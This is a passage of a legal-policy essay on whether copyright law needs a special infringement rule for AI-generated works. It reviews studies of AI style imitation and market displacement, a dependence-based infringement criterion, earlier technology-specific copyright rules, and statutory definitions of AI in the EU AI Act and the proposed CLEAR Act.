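If readers care mostly about an author's voice, a rule that protects only particular sentences does not protect what they are paying for. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well AI can imitate such a voice. They recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and asked them to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

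Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and, with the author's original passage in front of them, which was closer to its style.

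In the table, readers favoured the AI passage where the odds ratio is above 1 and the human passage where it is below 1.

| Readers | Judging | Odds ratio, AI with instructions only | Odds ratio, AI fine-tuned on the author | Chance that the fine-tuned AI passage wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closeness to style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
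| General | Closeness to style | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Quality of writing | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the expert readers' verdict. It also made the passages hard to detect as machine writing. A leading AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages generated from instructions alone, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, whereas the MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human work needed to turn the raw text into a publishable book.

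The passages shared little wording with the authors' own, so the ordinary infringement test would rarely find them infringing. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can produce appealing work in a writer's style without copying the writer's sentences. But the model competed against people imitating Atwood, not Atwood herself. The results show that a fine-tuned model imitates an author better than talented young writers do, but not whether readers would choose it over the author's next book. The three researchers also acknowledge that, because every comparison was blind, nobody knows whether readers would still prefer the model's passages if they were labeled as AI-written.

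They also don't ask for a new infringement test. They propose that fine-tuning on one author's works to imitate that author should not count as fair use, while developers of general models could train on books if they block imitations of individual authors. They also raise the possibility of making fair use depend on prominent disclosure that a text is AI-generated.

Even perfect imitation of a style would not settle whether AI needs a special infringement rule, because copyright leaves many valuable things free to use. An Illinois federal court explained in 1972 that Picasso might hold the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any artist could paint three women in the Cubist manner as long as they did not copy his picture. Bracha compares a style to a vocabulary or a set of skills. On that view, a style's value is a reason to leave it free, because the most useful styles are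 the ones other artists most need to learn from.

### What happened when AI entered creative markets

The best-designed study of displacement concerns stock images, the pictures that businesses and journalists license for websites and articles. In December 2022, a large marketplace began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It kept AI images out of some markets, mainly because pictures with brand names raised legal problems. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used these closed markets as a control group in a difference-in-differences analysis, subtracting the change in the closed markets after the decision from the change in the open ones. Prices were the same for all images, so price cuts could not explain the results.

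The newer *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) estimates that total image production rose by 136 per cent and total sales by 82 per cent. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent, and the number of artists selling such images fell by 29 per cent. The average quality of images rose by 10 per cent on the researchers' measure, so buyers gained. Artists may have moved into the closed markets to escape the competition, which would distort the comparison somewhat. The earlier paper found that production in niche markets shifted almost completely to AI.

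Some artists on two art-sharing sites also posted less after AI image generators arrived. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style work. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI as their main tool posted significantly less. Comic artists changed less, because a comic needs the same style from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues found the largest falls among illustrators who drew from the franchises, such as Pokémon, that AI images had crowded into most. Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared digital artists with craft artists on DeviantArt, which added its own image generator in November 2022, and found that the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than they would otherwise have done.

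The drop in posting on DeviantArt does not show that artists earned less, and competition may not explain all of it. The site also began using members' work as training data by default, so some artists may have posted less to keep their pictures out of the model, not because competition discouraged them. A rule about outputs would not help those artists.

Chakrabarty, Liu and their co-authors ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 randomly chosen self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. They counted a book as substantially AI-written if the detector attributed more than 25 per cent of its text to AI. Such books made up 20 per cent of the sample but earned only 11.3 per cent of revenue in the period around their launch. Their share of sales grew, however, to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.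 The bestselling of these AI-written books sold 80,431 copies.

The authors argue that these books took income from human writers. They report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Old titles accumulate and most sell fewer copies as they age, so revenue per title would probably have fallen even without AI. It is better to compare each book's sales up to 90 days after release. On that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where they earned 35 per cent more. AI text had appeared latest in that group and was least common there.

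AI books taking sales would produce that pattern, but the study is observational, and readers' tastes or a rise in human-written titles could account for some of it. Also, if the study's detector misses fine-tuned text as often as the one in the 2025 reader study did, some books in the "no AI" group were partly machine-written.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists, who overwhelmingly described the effects of generative AI as negative, with more stress and fewer job opportunities. Makridis, in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used federal data on jobs and earnings to compare US artistic occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models. In a summary for the polling company Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work,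 but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports little evidence so far that generative AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings. However, exposure to language models may be a poor measure for illustrators, who compete with image models, and an average for a whole occupation can fail to show a collapse in one part of it.

AI seems to be displacing human work in some markets, most clearly in stock images. But none of the market studies isolates the effect of imitating particular artists. A buyer who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car doesn't care whose style it is in. The reader study does isolate imitation, but it measured preferences between short passages rather than sales. Nobody has yet shown how much income artists lose because AI copies their individual styles, which is the loss that a rule on style would address.

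### Outputs that depend on a work without resembling it

Another argument for a special rule is that resemblance, the ordinary test, is the wrong one for AI. The badger resembles no page of the picture book, but the model might have been unable to draw it without training on the book. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an AI output should infringe an existing work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data.

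The two economists define this mathematically. They treat works as points in space, with similar works close together, and write *C* for the training collection. A generator *g* turns *C* into *g*(*C*), the set of everything the system can produce from it. They assume that *g* can always reproduce the works it started with, that adding works never reduces what it can produce, and that feeding its outputs back in yields nothing new. An output infringes a work *c* if it belongs to *g*(*C*) but not to *g*(*C* without *c*). An output is permissible if the system could still produce it whichever single work were removed from the collection.

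In one dimension, works are points on a line. Suppose there are four works, at 0, 2, 5 and 10, and the system can generate every point between the lowest and the highest.

| Work removed | What the system can still generate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 10 |
| 2 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 10 | 0 to 5 |

Only the outputs from 2 to 5 appear in every row, so only they are permissible. An output at 7 infringes the work at 10, even though it is closer to 5 than to 10, because the system cannot produce outputs beyond 5 without that work. An exact copy of the work at 5 is permissible, because the system could have reached that point by blending the works at 2 and 10.

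Liang and Lu offer their criterion as a complement to substantial similarity, so the exact copy at 5 would still infringe under the ordinary test. The criterion makes a difference in cases like the output at 7, which does not closely resemble any one work but relies on somebody's work.

A serious problem with the criterion is that it weakens an artist's claim as imitations of her work spread, which is when she needs it most. Suppose someone publishes an AI picture at 8, which infringes the work at 10, and the developer adds the picture to the training collection. The system can now reach 8 without the work at 10, so the permissible range grows to run from 2 to 8. The output at 7 becomes lawful, and so does the picture at 8 itself. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the collection always enlarges the permissible set.

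They also prove that, as collections grow very large, the permissible share of all possible outputs approaches 100 per cent in fields where new works seldom differ much from existing ones, because there is nearly always another way to arrive at the same output. In fields where radically new works keep appearing, some outputs can go on infringing indefinitely. They suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may belong to the first group, and literary fiction and avant-garde art to the second. If so, the rule would help celebrated innovators but do very little for the self-published romance and thriller writers whose markets AI books have entered.

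Claims based on several works together are stronger. If one illustrator owns the works at both 5 and 10, removing both leaves the system able to generate only the points from 0 to 2. An output at 3 then infringes her portfolio, although it infringes neither work separately. This gives a precise form to Sobel's suggestion that protected expression can span several works. But it also makes what users may lawfully make depend on who owns which works, and a publisher could enlarge its claims by buying catalogues.

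Applying the criterion to a real system would be hard. Retraining a large model without one book, to see whether it could still draw a badger, is usually too expensive. Liang and Lu mention cheaper approximations, such as making a model "unlearn" a work or checking whether models trained without the work produce similar outputs. The criterion is also difficult to apply in principle, because a language model that picks words at random gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so hardly anything is strictly impossible without a given book. A court would need to decide how improbable an output must become when the book is removed, and the definition sets no threshold.

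Liang and Lu note that their definition could apply equally to human creative processes, which makes it an awkward basis for an AI-specific rule. Many novelists could not have written their books without some particular earlier novel, and the Cubists who came after Picasso depended on him at least as heavily as the badger depends on the picture book. An advocate of the rule who doesn't think they all infringed has to explain why dependence is wrong only when a machine does it. One possible explanation is scale. Another is that dependence is easier to prove for a machine, since an expert can in principle retrain a model without a book but cannot make Ana forget one. That would make the rule easier for a court to apply to machines, but it doesn't explain why a machine's dependence does more harm than a person's.

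### The same badger by hand

The simplest objection to a special rule for AI is that it would treat identical pictures differently. Suppose Ana's pencil drawing of a badger and Cara's AI-generated one look the same and hang in the same shop. It is hard to say why only Cara should pay when both pictures compete equally with the illustrator and customers may not be able to tell which is which.

Supporters can answer that copyright already treats identical works differently based on how they were made, since it allows independent creation and soundalike recordings. But both rules depend on what the maker took from the owner. Ana drew on the illustrator's book and so did Cara's model, which means the two cases differ only in the tool used.

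A better answer is that the law often restricts a powerful method more than a weak one with the same result. Fishing rules may limit trawlers and leave anglers alone, though a trawler's cod is no different from an angler's. This is a good argument for regulating volume, but infringement law deals with one work at a time. An infringement rule for AI would catch Cara, who made one badger for a village festival, and would miss a company that hired fifty people to imitate the illustrator by hand. A threshold based on the number of pictures would fit the argument better, though Congress would then be writing something closer to a production limit than a copyright rule. (Deciding what counts as an AI picture when a person has worked on it too is a drafting problem for a later section.)

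### Exclusive rights in style

Congress could avoid unequal treatment by protecting style against everyone, but that would bind human artists too. The US music industry saw something similar when the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that the 2013 hit "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, notes that the songs differed in melody, lyrics and rhythm, and warns that stretching copyright to cover style would give owners control over human authors as well as AI models.

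A rule written only for AI might later spread to other contexts. Bracha predicts that once copyright covers style in one context, owners will press for it in others, and he observes that rights people can sell attract constant lobbying to expand them. If it is wrong for a model to learn an illustrator's style, her publisher will soon ask why a rival's employee may learn it. The prediction is plausible but not certain, since Congress has confined some copyright rules to one kind of work or machine, as the next section describes.

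The US Copyright Office considered protection for style in July 2024 but did not recommend it. It took creators' concerns seriously and thought remedies should be available for this kind of harm, but it gave several reasons for not creating a new right.

Section 102(b) excludes ideas from copyright, and the Office agreed with commenters that protecting style would be inconsistent with that exclusion. Even the film studios' trade association, which usually favours strong copyright, told the Office that the law grants no exclusive rights over artistic style. The Office also thought that in most cases nobody could define an artist's style separately from a particular work. Without a definition, judges and users could not tell how far a right over style extended.

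Another reason was to protect the freedom of later artists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Office that restricting something as elusive as a style would narrow what the public may say. Google argued that such a restriction would "inhibit creativity and impoverish the public domain". Google has an obvious interest in the outcome because it sells AI image tools, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A satirist who depicts a politician in the manner of a children's illustrator is using the style to say something, whether the satirist draws by hand or uses AI.

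The Office also pointed to existing law. If an output "in the style of" an artist copies protected elements of a particular work, the ordinary infringement test applies. The Lanham Act, the federal law on unfair competition, can apply to sellers who pass off imitations as an artist's own work. The Federal Trade Commission told the Office that mimicking a creator's style may be an unfair or deceptive practice, especially if it deceives consumers or exploits the creator's reputation. Some states protect a person's identity broadly enough that the protection may cover a style closely associated with a performer. Some developers had begun to block requests that named living artists.

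These remedies work best when buyers are misled, as people searching for Kelly McKernan might be. Bracha likewise thinks the right response to false association is a right of accurate attribution, which would let an artist stop others from presenting work as hers but not from using her style. But these remedies do much less for an illustrator whose customers know the badger is artificial and buy it because it is cheap. Adobe, which makes image software, proposed to fill part of this gap by letting artists sue people who intentionally use AI tools to imitate their personal style for commercial gain.

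The Office qualified its decision with the words "at this time" and said it might revisit the matter if existing protections proved inadequate. The evidence above on readers' preferences and stock-image sales all appeared later. That evidence may strengthen the case that artists are losing money, but it does not make styles easier to define or answer the objection under section 102(b).

In the same report, the Office did call for a new federal law against realistic fakes of people's voices and appearance, citing the "speed, precision, and scale" of AI. But it recommended that the law cover digital replicas "whether generated by AI or otherwise", so the wrong would lie in the deceptive replica rather than in the use of AI.

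### Copyright, or some other policy

Critics of a special rule often accept that artists face real harm but argue that copyright is the wrong response. González Salmerón quotes the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann as saying "We shouldn't be using copyright law as labor policy". Bracha distinguishes the worry that artists may lose their incomes from the worries that people may lose the chance to do creative work they find fulfilling and that culture may lose the pool of working artists from which new movements such as Impressionism or hip-hop emerge. Raising the price of AI pictures addresses these worries only indirectly. He would rather regulate or tax the technology and support human creativity directly, though he does not work out the details.

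The theoretical paper *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) proposes a tax on the volume of AI output. Each additional AI work crowds the market slightly for everyone else, and the tax, like one on pollution, would make producers pay for this harm, which they otherwise ignore. The proposal fits the evidence from stock images and novels better than a right in style does, because it applies whether or not an output imitates anyone. It would still require a way to identify AI output, and unless the rate varied, it would charge the same for good and bad pictures.

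Foong suggests a middle course of AI-specific rules outside copyright, based on the principles of unfair competition law. Regulators could require AI companies to pay compensation or build in safeguards when their systems exploit a creator's style or reputation, while human artists would remain free to imitate. The weakness is that fairness is vague. Foong acknowledges that Australian courts have refused to recognise a general wrong of unfair competition, and that one judge called it "judicial indulgence of idiosyncratic notions" of fairness. A statute could be more precise, but it would have to define when an imitation takes too much of a style, a question that copyright has avoided.

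Public money is not a simple substitute either. In *Les Misérables?*, a study of artists in Europe, Laliotis and Makridis (2026) found that changes in overall cultural spending are not enough on their own to narrow the gaps in pay and job quality. They favour policies that target cultural workers' labour-market risks more directly.

The main reply is that copyright already exists and already pays creators. The Marketing Science Institute's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of Goldberg and Lam's paper, argues that copyright protection can compensate human producers and slow their displacement by making AI images more expensive to produce. This is a reasonable argument for charging developers for training works, but a weaker one for a new infringement test, because most AI images in the stock-image market would not infringe under any test based on one artist's style and would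 cost no more to produce than before.

The money from copyright also goes to the copyright owners, who are not always the artists. González Salmerón reports the EFF's criticism that copyright mostly serves large media companies and that creative workers often see little of the money. An illustrator who has sold her copyrights to a publisher might gain nothing from a stronger right in her drawings unless Congress gave it to her personally. A right in style would help only people with a recognisable style, which few of the photographers who stopped selling pictures of petrol stations and office meetings would have had.

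## Earlier copyright rules written for one technology

Congress and the British Parliament have written copyright rules specifically for piano rolls, digital tape recorders, cable television, and computers that produce works with no human author. They show how well such a rule works after the technology it describes changes. The rules are not exact precedents for a special AI rule, because none of them created a separate infringement test for copies made with one tool.

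### Piano rolls and the compulsory licence

A player piano performs a song from a perforated paper roll, sounding a note when a hole in the roll lets air into the matching duct. By 1902 Americans were using at least 70,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year. The Apollo Company sold rolls of "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe" without paying White-Smith, which published the sheet music. In a commentary on the case, Charles Cronin explains that White-Smith sued because it feared it could no longer profit from sheet music as rolls became popular.

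The statute then in force gave the owner of a musical composition the sole right to print, publish and copy it, so the case depended on what counted as a copy. White-Smith argued that music is meant for the ear as writing is for the eye, and that the law therefore covered every means of reproducing a tune. Apollo replied that Congress had protected only tangible things, in this case the printed sheets. The Supreme Court sided with Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), where Justice Day defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most witnesses agreed that even the people who made piano rolls could not read them as a pianist reads a score, so he treated the rolls as "parts of a machine".

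Congress had plainly drafted the statute with paper in mind and had not mentioned player pianos. For example, an infringer had to forfeit a dollar for every sheet. Justice Day took such details as evidence of what "copy" meant. He also doubted that Congress had meant to outlaw the music box, which was already familiar when it passed these laws. He accepted that Apollo might be using songs without paying for them, but thought that was a matter for the legislature. Justice Holmes did not feel justified in dissenting, given earlier American and English rulings. He still thought that any mechanical reproduction of a tune should in principle be a copy, and that Congress should amend the statute if it was too narrow.

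Under Justice Day's definition, an AI model's weights could hardly be a copy of anything, because nobody can read a song or see a picture in them. Early computer code raised a similar difficulty. *Music tells us of things we have not seen*, an article on the case, points out that programmers punched code on paper that people struggled to read without a machine. Congress removed the obstacle in the 1976 Act by defining copies to include objects that reveal a work only with a machine's help.

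Congress dealt with piano rolls much sooner, in the Copyright Act of 1909. It gave songwriters control over "parts of instruments serving to reproduce mechanically the musical work", but it limited that control because lawmakers feared that one large manufacturer, Aeolian, would buy exclusive rights and monopolise the trade. Once the owner had allowed one mechanical reproduction of a song, anyone else could make their own by paying two cents for each roll or record. Lawyers call this a compulsory licence, because the owner cannot refuse it.

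The licence outlived the player piano because its 1909 wording also covered phonograph records, which reproduced music mechanically too. Congress rewrote the provision in 1976 and added a blanket licence for streaming services in 2018. The Mechanical Licensing Collective now collects royalties from those services and pays songwriters and music publishers. The royalty rate became the most outdated part of the 1909 rule. It stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time inflation had removed most of its value.

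Rechardt (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, lists the phonogram (a sound recording) among the technologies copyright adapted to, and warns that regulating AI could undermine the markets in which creative and technology companies have usually reached agreement. The phonogram doesn't support that argument well, since American songwriters earned money from records because Congress intervened, and the licence it imposed took away their right to refuse permission.

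### Digital tape recorders and the MP3 player

Music on cassette sounds a little worse with each generation of copying, but a digital copy of a digital copy sounds almost the same as the original. When digital recorders reached consumers in the 1980s, record companies worried that people could make thousands of near-perfect copies from one disc. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required anyone who made or imported a "digital audio recording device" to pay a royalty and build in a Serial Copy Management System. The system read codes in the music and allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies.

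In 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the major record companies, sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files. It asked for royalties and an order to stop sales, because the Rio had no copy management system. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999). Judge O'Scannlain worked through three definitions, each of which depended on the next.

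| Term in the Act | What Congress required | Why the Rio did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Digital audio recording device | A machine whose digital recording function has the "primary purpose" of making digital audio copied recordings for private use | The Rio could not make a digital audio copied recording |
| Digital audio copied recording | A digital reproduction of a digital musical recording, made directly from that recording or indirectly from a transmission | The Rio copied only from a computer's hard drive, over a cable, which is not a transmission |
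| Digital musical recording | An object that holds "only sounds" and material incidental to them, and no computer programs | A hard drive also holds word processors, databases and other programs |

The trial judge had refused to block sales of the Rio but thought this reading of the definitions was wrong, because any manufacturer could then escape the Act by passing music through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be true, but replied that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". An ordinary computer was not a recording device under the Act either, since its recording function mainly serves data and programs. Diamond produced a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations over the Act, who said that the industries involved had agreed to leave computers out and that the computer industry would otherwise have fought the bill.

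Congress knew that computers could copy music when it excluded them, so the gap was not simply a failure of foresight. Within seven years, computers had become the machines that worried the record companies. An early draft covered sounds fixed "by any method now known or later developed", the phrase Congress had used in 1976 to allow for future technology. That draft would still not have covered the Rio, because it also required the object holding the sounds to contain nothing else.

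Applying the Act to the Rio would have achieved little anyway, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes for a copy management system to act on. Congress has never extended the Act to computers or MP3 players, and the digital tape recorders it was written for never became popular with ordinary consumers.

An AI rule that depended on a tool's primary purpose would have the same problem. Ben made his poster in an image editor, whose primary purpose is editing pictures. If the editor also had a feature that generated pictures from a prompt, a rule written for AI generators might not cover the editor, even though that feature did the same job as Cara's image model.

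### Cable television and Aereo

Early cable companies picked up television broadcasts with large antennas and sent them to subscribers by wire. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that this did not count as performing the programmes, so the companies owed copyright owners nothing. Congress changed that in the 1976 Act. A general provision, the Transmit Clause, made it a public performance to transmit a work to the public "by means of any device or process". Another provision, specific to cable systems, gave them a compulsory licence, which let them carry broadcasts for a statutory fee without negotiating with each owner.

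Aereo streamed live television through a separate tiny antenna for each viewer. An appeals court had allowed the service to continue, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in June 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*, the Court held that Aereo publicly performed programmes when it let subscribers watch them at about the same time as the broadcast.

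Justice Breyer's majority opinion in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014) relied mainly on Aereo's resemblance to a cable company, not just on the words "any device or process". Justice Scalia called this "guilt by resemblance". According to a case summary on JD Supra, he objected to three steps in the reasoning: Congress amended the Act to cover cable systems, Aereo looks a lot like a cable system, and therefore Aereo performs.

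Scalia also predicted that later courts would struggle to decide how much resemblance is enough. Cable companies in 1976 offered no remote recording or playback, so it was unclear how a judge should compare them with a service that sent subscribers only recorded programmes. The majority tried to contain the problem by limiting its ruling. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Uses The Bizarre 'Looks Like A Cable Duck' Test* (2014) quotes the majority's statement that the ruling does not settle whether "different kinds of providers in different contexts" also perform, and predicts a lot of litigation over cloud storage.

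The result was defensible, because Aereo sold much the same service that Congress meant to cover in 1976, and its thousands of antennas looked like a way of avoiding the law. But Scalia was right that resemblance to a cable company is a poor guide for the next company. A business cannot tell from the text of the Transmit Clause how close that resemblance can be before it has to pay.

Aereo lost because its service was enough like a cable system to infringe, so it asked to pay the cable fee under the compulsory licence that Congress had given cable systems. The Copyright Office took the view that the licence did not extend to internet retransmission, and a federal judge in New York rejected Aereo's argument in October 2014. The company filed for bankruptcy the following month.

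### Britain's computer-generated works

The British rule covers who owns a work rather than whether it infringes, but it is the only one of these rules that lawmakers wrote with artificial intelligence in mind. *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (Ong, 2025) explains that the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for such a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as its author. Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year of creation, and the deemed author gets no moral rights, such as the right to be named.

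In a 1986 white paper, two years before the Act, the government recommended against such a rule, finding "no practical problems" without one (Goold, 2021, *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*). Software and computing companies lobbied for protection because they feared that competitors could freely copy what their machines produced. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) reports, from archival research, that the lobbyists wanted protection like that for sound recordings, which do not have to be original. Parliament instead placed computer-generated works in a category where originality is required. The minister, Lord Young, described the bill as "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The government was thinking of weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems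 (programs that applied specialists' rules).

British courts have ruled on section 9(3) once. In *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), the High Court considered a video game called Pocket Money, whose software produced in-between images from the frames before and after them. CMS's *Computer software copyright* reports that the judge treated these images as computer-generated works. Their author was the person at Nova who designed the game and wrote its code, not the player whose moves made the images appear.

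A later case, *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), shows how easily a court can avoid the provision. Both sides relied on section 9(3) in a dispute over financial charts that a program had generated. The Court of Appeal found that the developer had made enough creative choices, such as colours and fonts, to be an ordinary human author, so it did not have to interpret the provision.

Goold's deeper objection is that the provision is either meaningless or unjustified. Since 2009, British courts have generally understood originality as a human author's own intellectual creation, but section 9(3) applies only where there is no human author. If a computer-generated work must be original, the person who supplied the originality would own an ordinary copyright without any special rule. If it need not be original, Parliament has protected unoriginal material for reasons nobody has explained well.

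The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 18, accepts that there seems to be a contradiction but doubts that a court would find that the provision can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect. It also says that the author of a chatbot's answer will usually be the person who typed the prompt. That is hard to reconcile with *Nova*, where the court treated the programmer, not the player, as the author. If Cara had made her badger in Britain, she and the model's developer could both claim to have made the "arrangements necessary".

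The reason for the rule has also weakened. In the 1980s it was expensive to produce a work by computer, and protection encouraged people to invest. The government now points out that an AI system can produce such works in large quantities at very low cost. In its consultation, which closed in February 2025, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant part of the online survey opposed keeping the protection. Many of the responses came from creative workers and their organisations, but AI companies did little to defend the rule, and OpenAI told the government that removing it would not affect the company. However, about a third of respondents answered a later question about the effects of removal, and 41 per cent of them expected a negative effect on their organisation.

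The government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping ordinary copyright for works that people make with AI's help. Parliament had not removed it by late 2026. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter dated October 13, the chair of the culture committee was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject. The letter covers labelling, licensing and digital replicas, but not computer-generated works.

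### Why some rules lasted

These are only a few cases, and lawyers tend to remember the rules that went wrong. Still, the mechanical licence has paid songwriters for more than a century, partly because of its wording. In 1909 Congress attached the payment to an act, putting a song on an object that would play it, whatever form the object took. In 1992 it attached duties to a machine, defined by its main purpose and by what else was stored alongside the music, and ordinary computers fell outside both conditions.

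What happened to each rule also depended partly on who relied on it. Songwriters, publishers and record companies had money at stake in the mechanical licence, so they had reason to go back to Congress when a new format did not fit it. The computer industry had strong reasons to oppose extending the 1992 Act. In Britain, few people seem to have used section 9(3), so few would miss it if it were repealed, although its definition would cover many outputs of today's AI systems.

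The licence also had a simpler purpose than a special infringement test would have. It sets a price for copying, and if a new format falls outside it, the copyright owner and the user can still negotiate or Congress can amend the statute. An infringement test determines whether somebody like Cara broke the law at all, so mistakes about its scope are more serious. The licence's history is therefore better evidence for charging AI developers a fee than for judging AI outputs by a different standard.

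Neutral wording also has drawbacks. Congress wrote "any device or process" in 1976, and nearly four decades later the justices still disagreed about what it covered. US courts have yet to decide whether a model can be a copy under the 1976 definition. In the piano-roll case, the statute named no machine, but the Court still read it narrowly. Neutral wording works only if judges are willing to apply it to things its drafters had not seen. Still, the Court in *Aereo* could apply the existing words to a new service, whereas the definitions in the Rio case prevented the judges from doing so.

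Congress could use the 1909 method for AI by describing an act, such as selling pictures in a living artist's manner, without naming the tool. That rule would probably still work as technology changes. It would also apply to Ana's pencil drawing of the badger, which supporters of an AI-only rule want to leave alone. To cover only Cara's picture, Congress would have to define the tool.

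## Defining AI in a statute and proving that AI was used

Suppose Congress decides that Cara's badger should infringe and that Ana's identical pencil drawing should not. The statute would have to define which tools count as AI. It would also have to specify how much of a picture the tool must have made, since many pictures are made partly by a person and partly by a machine. Finally, it would have to establish whether the illustrator must prove that Cara used AI or Cara must prove that she did not.

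### What counts as AI

Legislators have already defined AI for other purposes. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and Article 3(1) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this into seven elements, most of which exclude few systems. Anything that runs on a computer is machine-based. A system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no person controlled or specified exactly. Adaptiveness is optional. The definition therefore excludes software mainly by requiring that a system infer how to generate its outputs.

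The Commission explains that a system "infers" if its developers built it with machine learning or encoded human knowledge as rules and facts from which the program draws conclusions. The second group includes early medical expert systems and older language software that analyses sentences by their grammar. But recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes software that only carries out "rules defined solely by natural persons".

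The Commission's definition of AI includes a medical expert system that applies rules supplied by doctors, but excludes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position by a fixed formula. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the chess program can also apply rules that people supplied. The Commission also excludes spreadsheets, database searches, sales charts and forecasts that simply repeat an average. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear regression (fitting a line to data), although it concedes that they can infer. It treats long use as one sign that a system does no more than "basic data processing".

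A definition of AI that stops covering software once it becomes familiar may suit a regulator, but it would be strange in copyright. Image models will be an old technique by 2040, and an artist who wanted protection from them in 2026 would not expect to lose it for that reason.

The European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that nobody can list every system on either side of it. Its guidelines are not binding, and it promises in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update them as new cases arise. The EU can tolerate this uncertainty because the Act imposes duties only for prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few other categories, which leaves out the vast majority of AI systems. An AI-specific infringement rule would have no such limit, so anyone who used a system that met the definition to make a picture in a style like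 the illustrator's could owe damages.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, on February 10, 2026. The bill would require anyone who uses a training dataset to train or release a generative AI model to send the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office, a notice summarising each copyrighted work in the dataset. For a new model, the notice would be due at least 30 days before commercial use or release. The Register would publish the notices in an online database.

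A copyright owner could sue a developer that failed to file. The court could order the developer to stop using the work until it filed, award the owner attorney's fees, and impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million a year. The penalty would go to the Copyright Office. The bill would not change what counts as infringement.

The proposed CLEAR Act counts any automated system as artificial intelligence if it is designed for "a task typically associated with human intelligence or cognitive function". IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026) interprets the bill's definitions as a sign that the drafters wanted a wide scope. Taken alone, the definition of AI covers a pocket calculator, since clerks once did arithmetic. It also depends on what people typically associate with human intelligence, which changes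 as machines take over more tasks.

The drafters also define a narrower term, "generative AI model," as a "combination of computer code and numerical values" that uses AI to generate "expressive material" such as text, images, audio or video. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* calls both definitions relatively broad but notes that reporting is limited to registered works and certain pre-1972 sound recordings.

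The duty also applies only to people who use a training dataset, so a calculator company would have nothing to report however broadly a court read "artificial intelligence". The definition's breadth therefore does little harm in the bill. It would do much more if Congress copied the definition into an infringement rule without the dataset requirement.

### Five test cases

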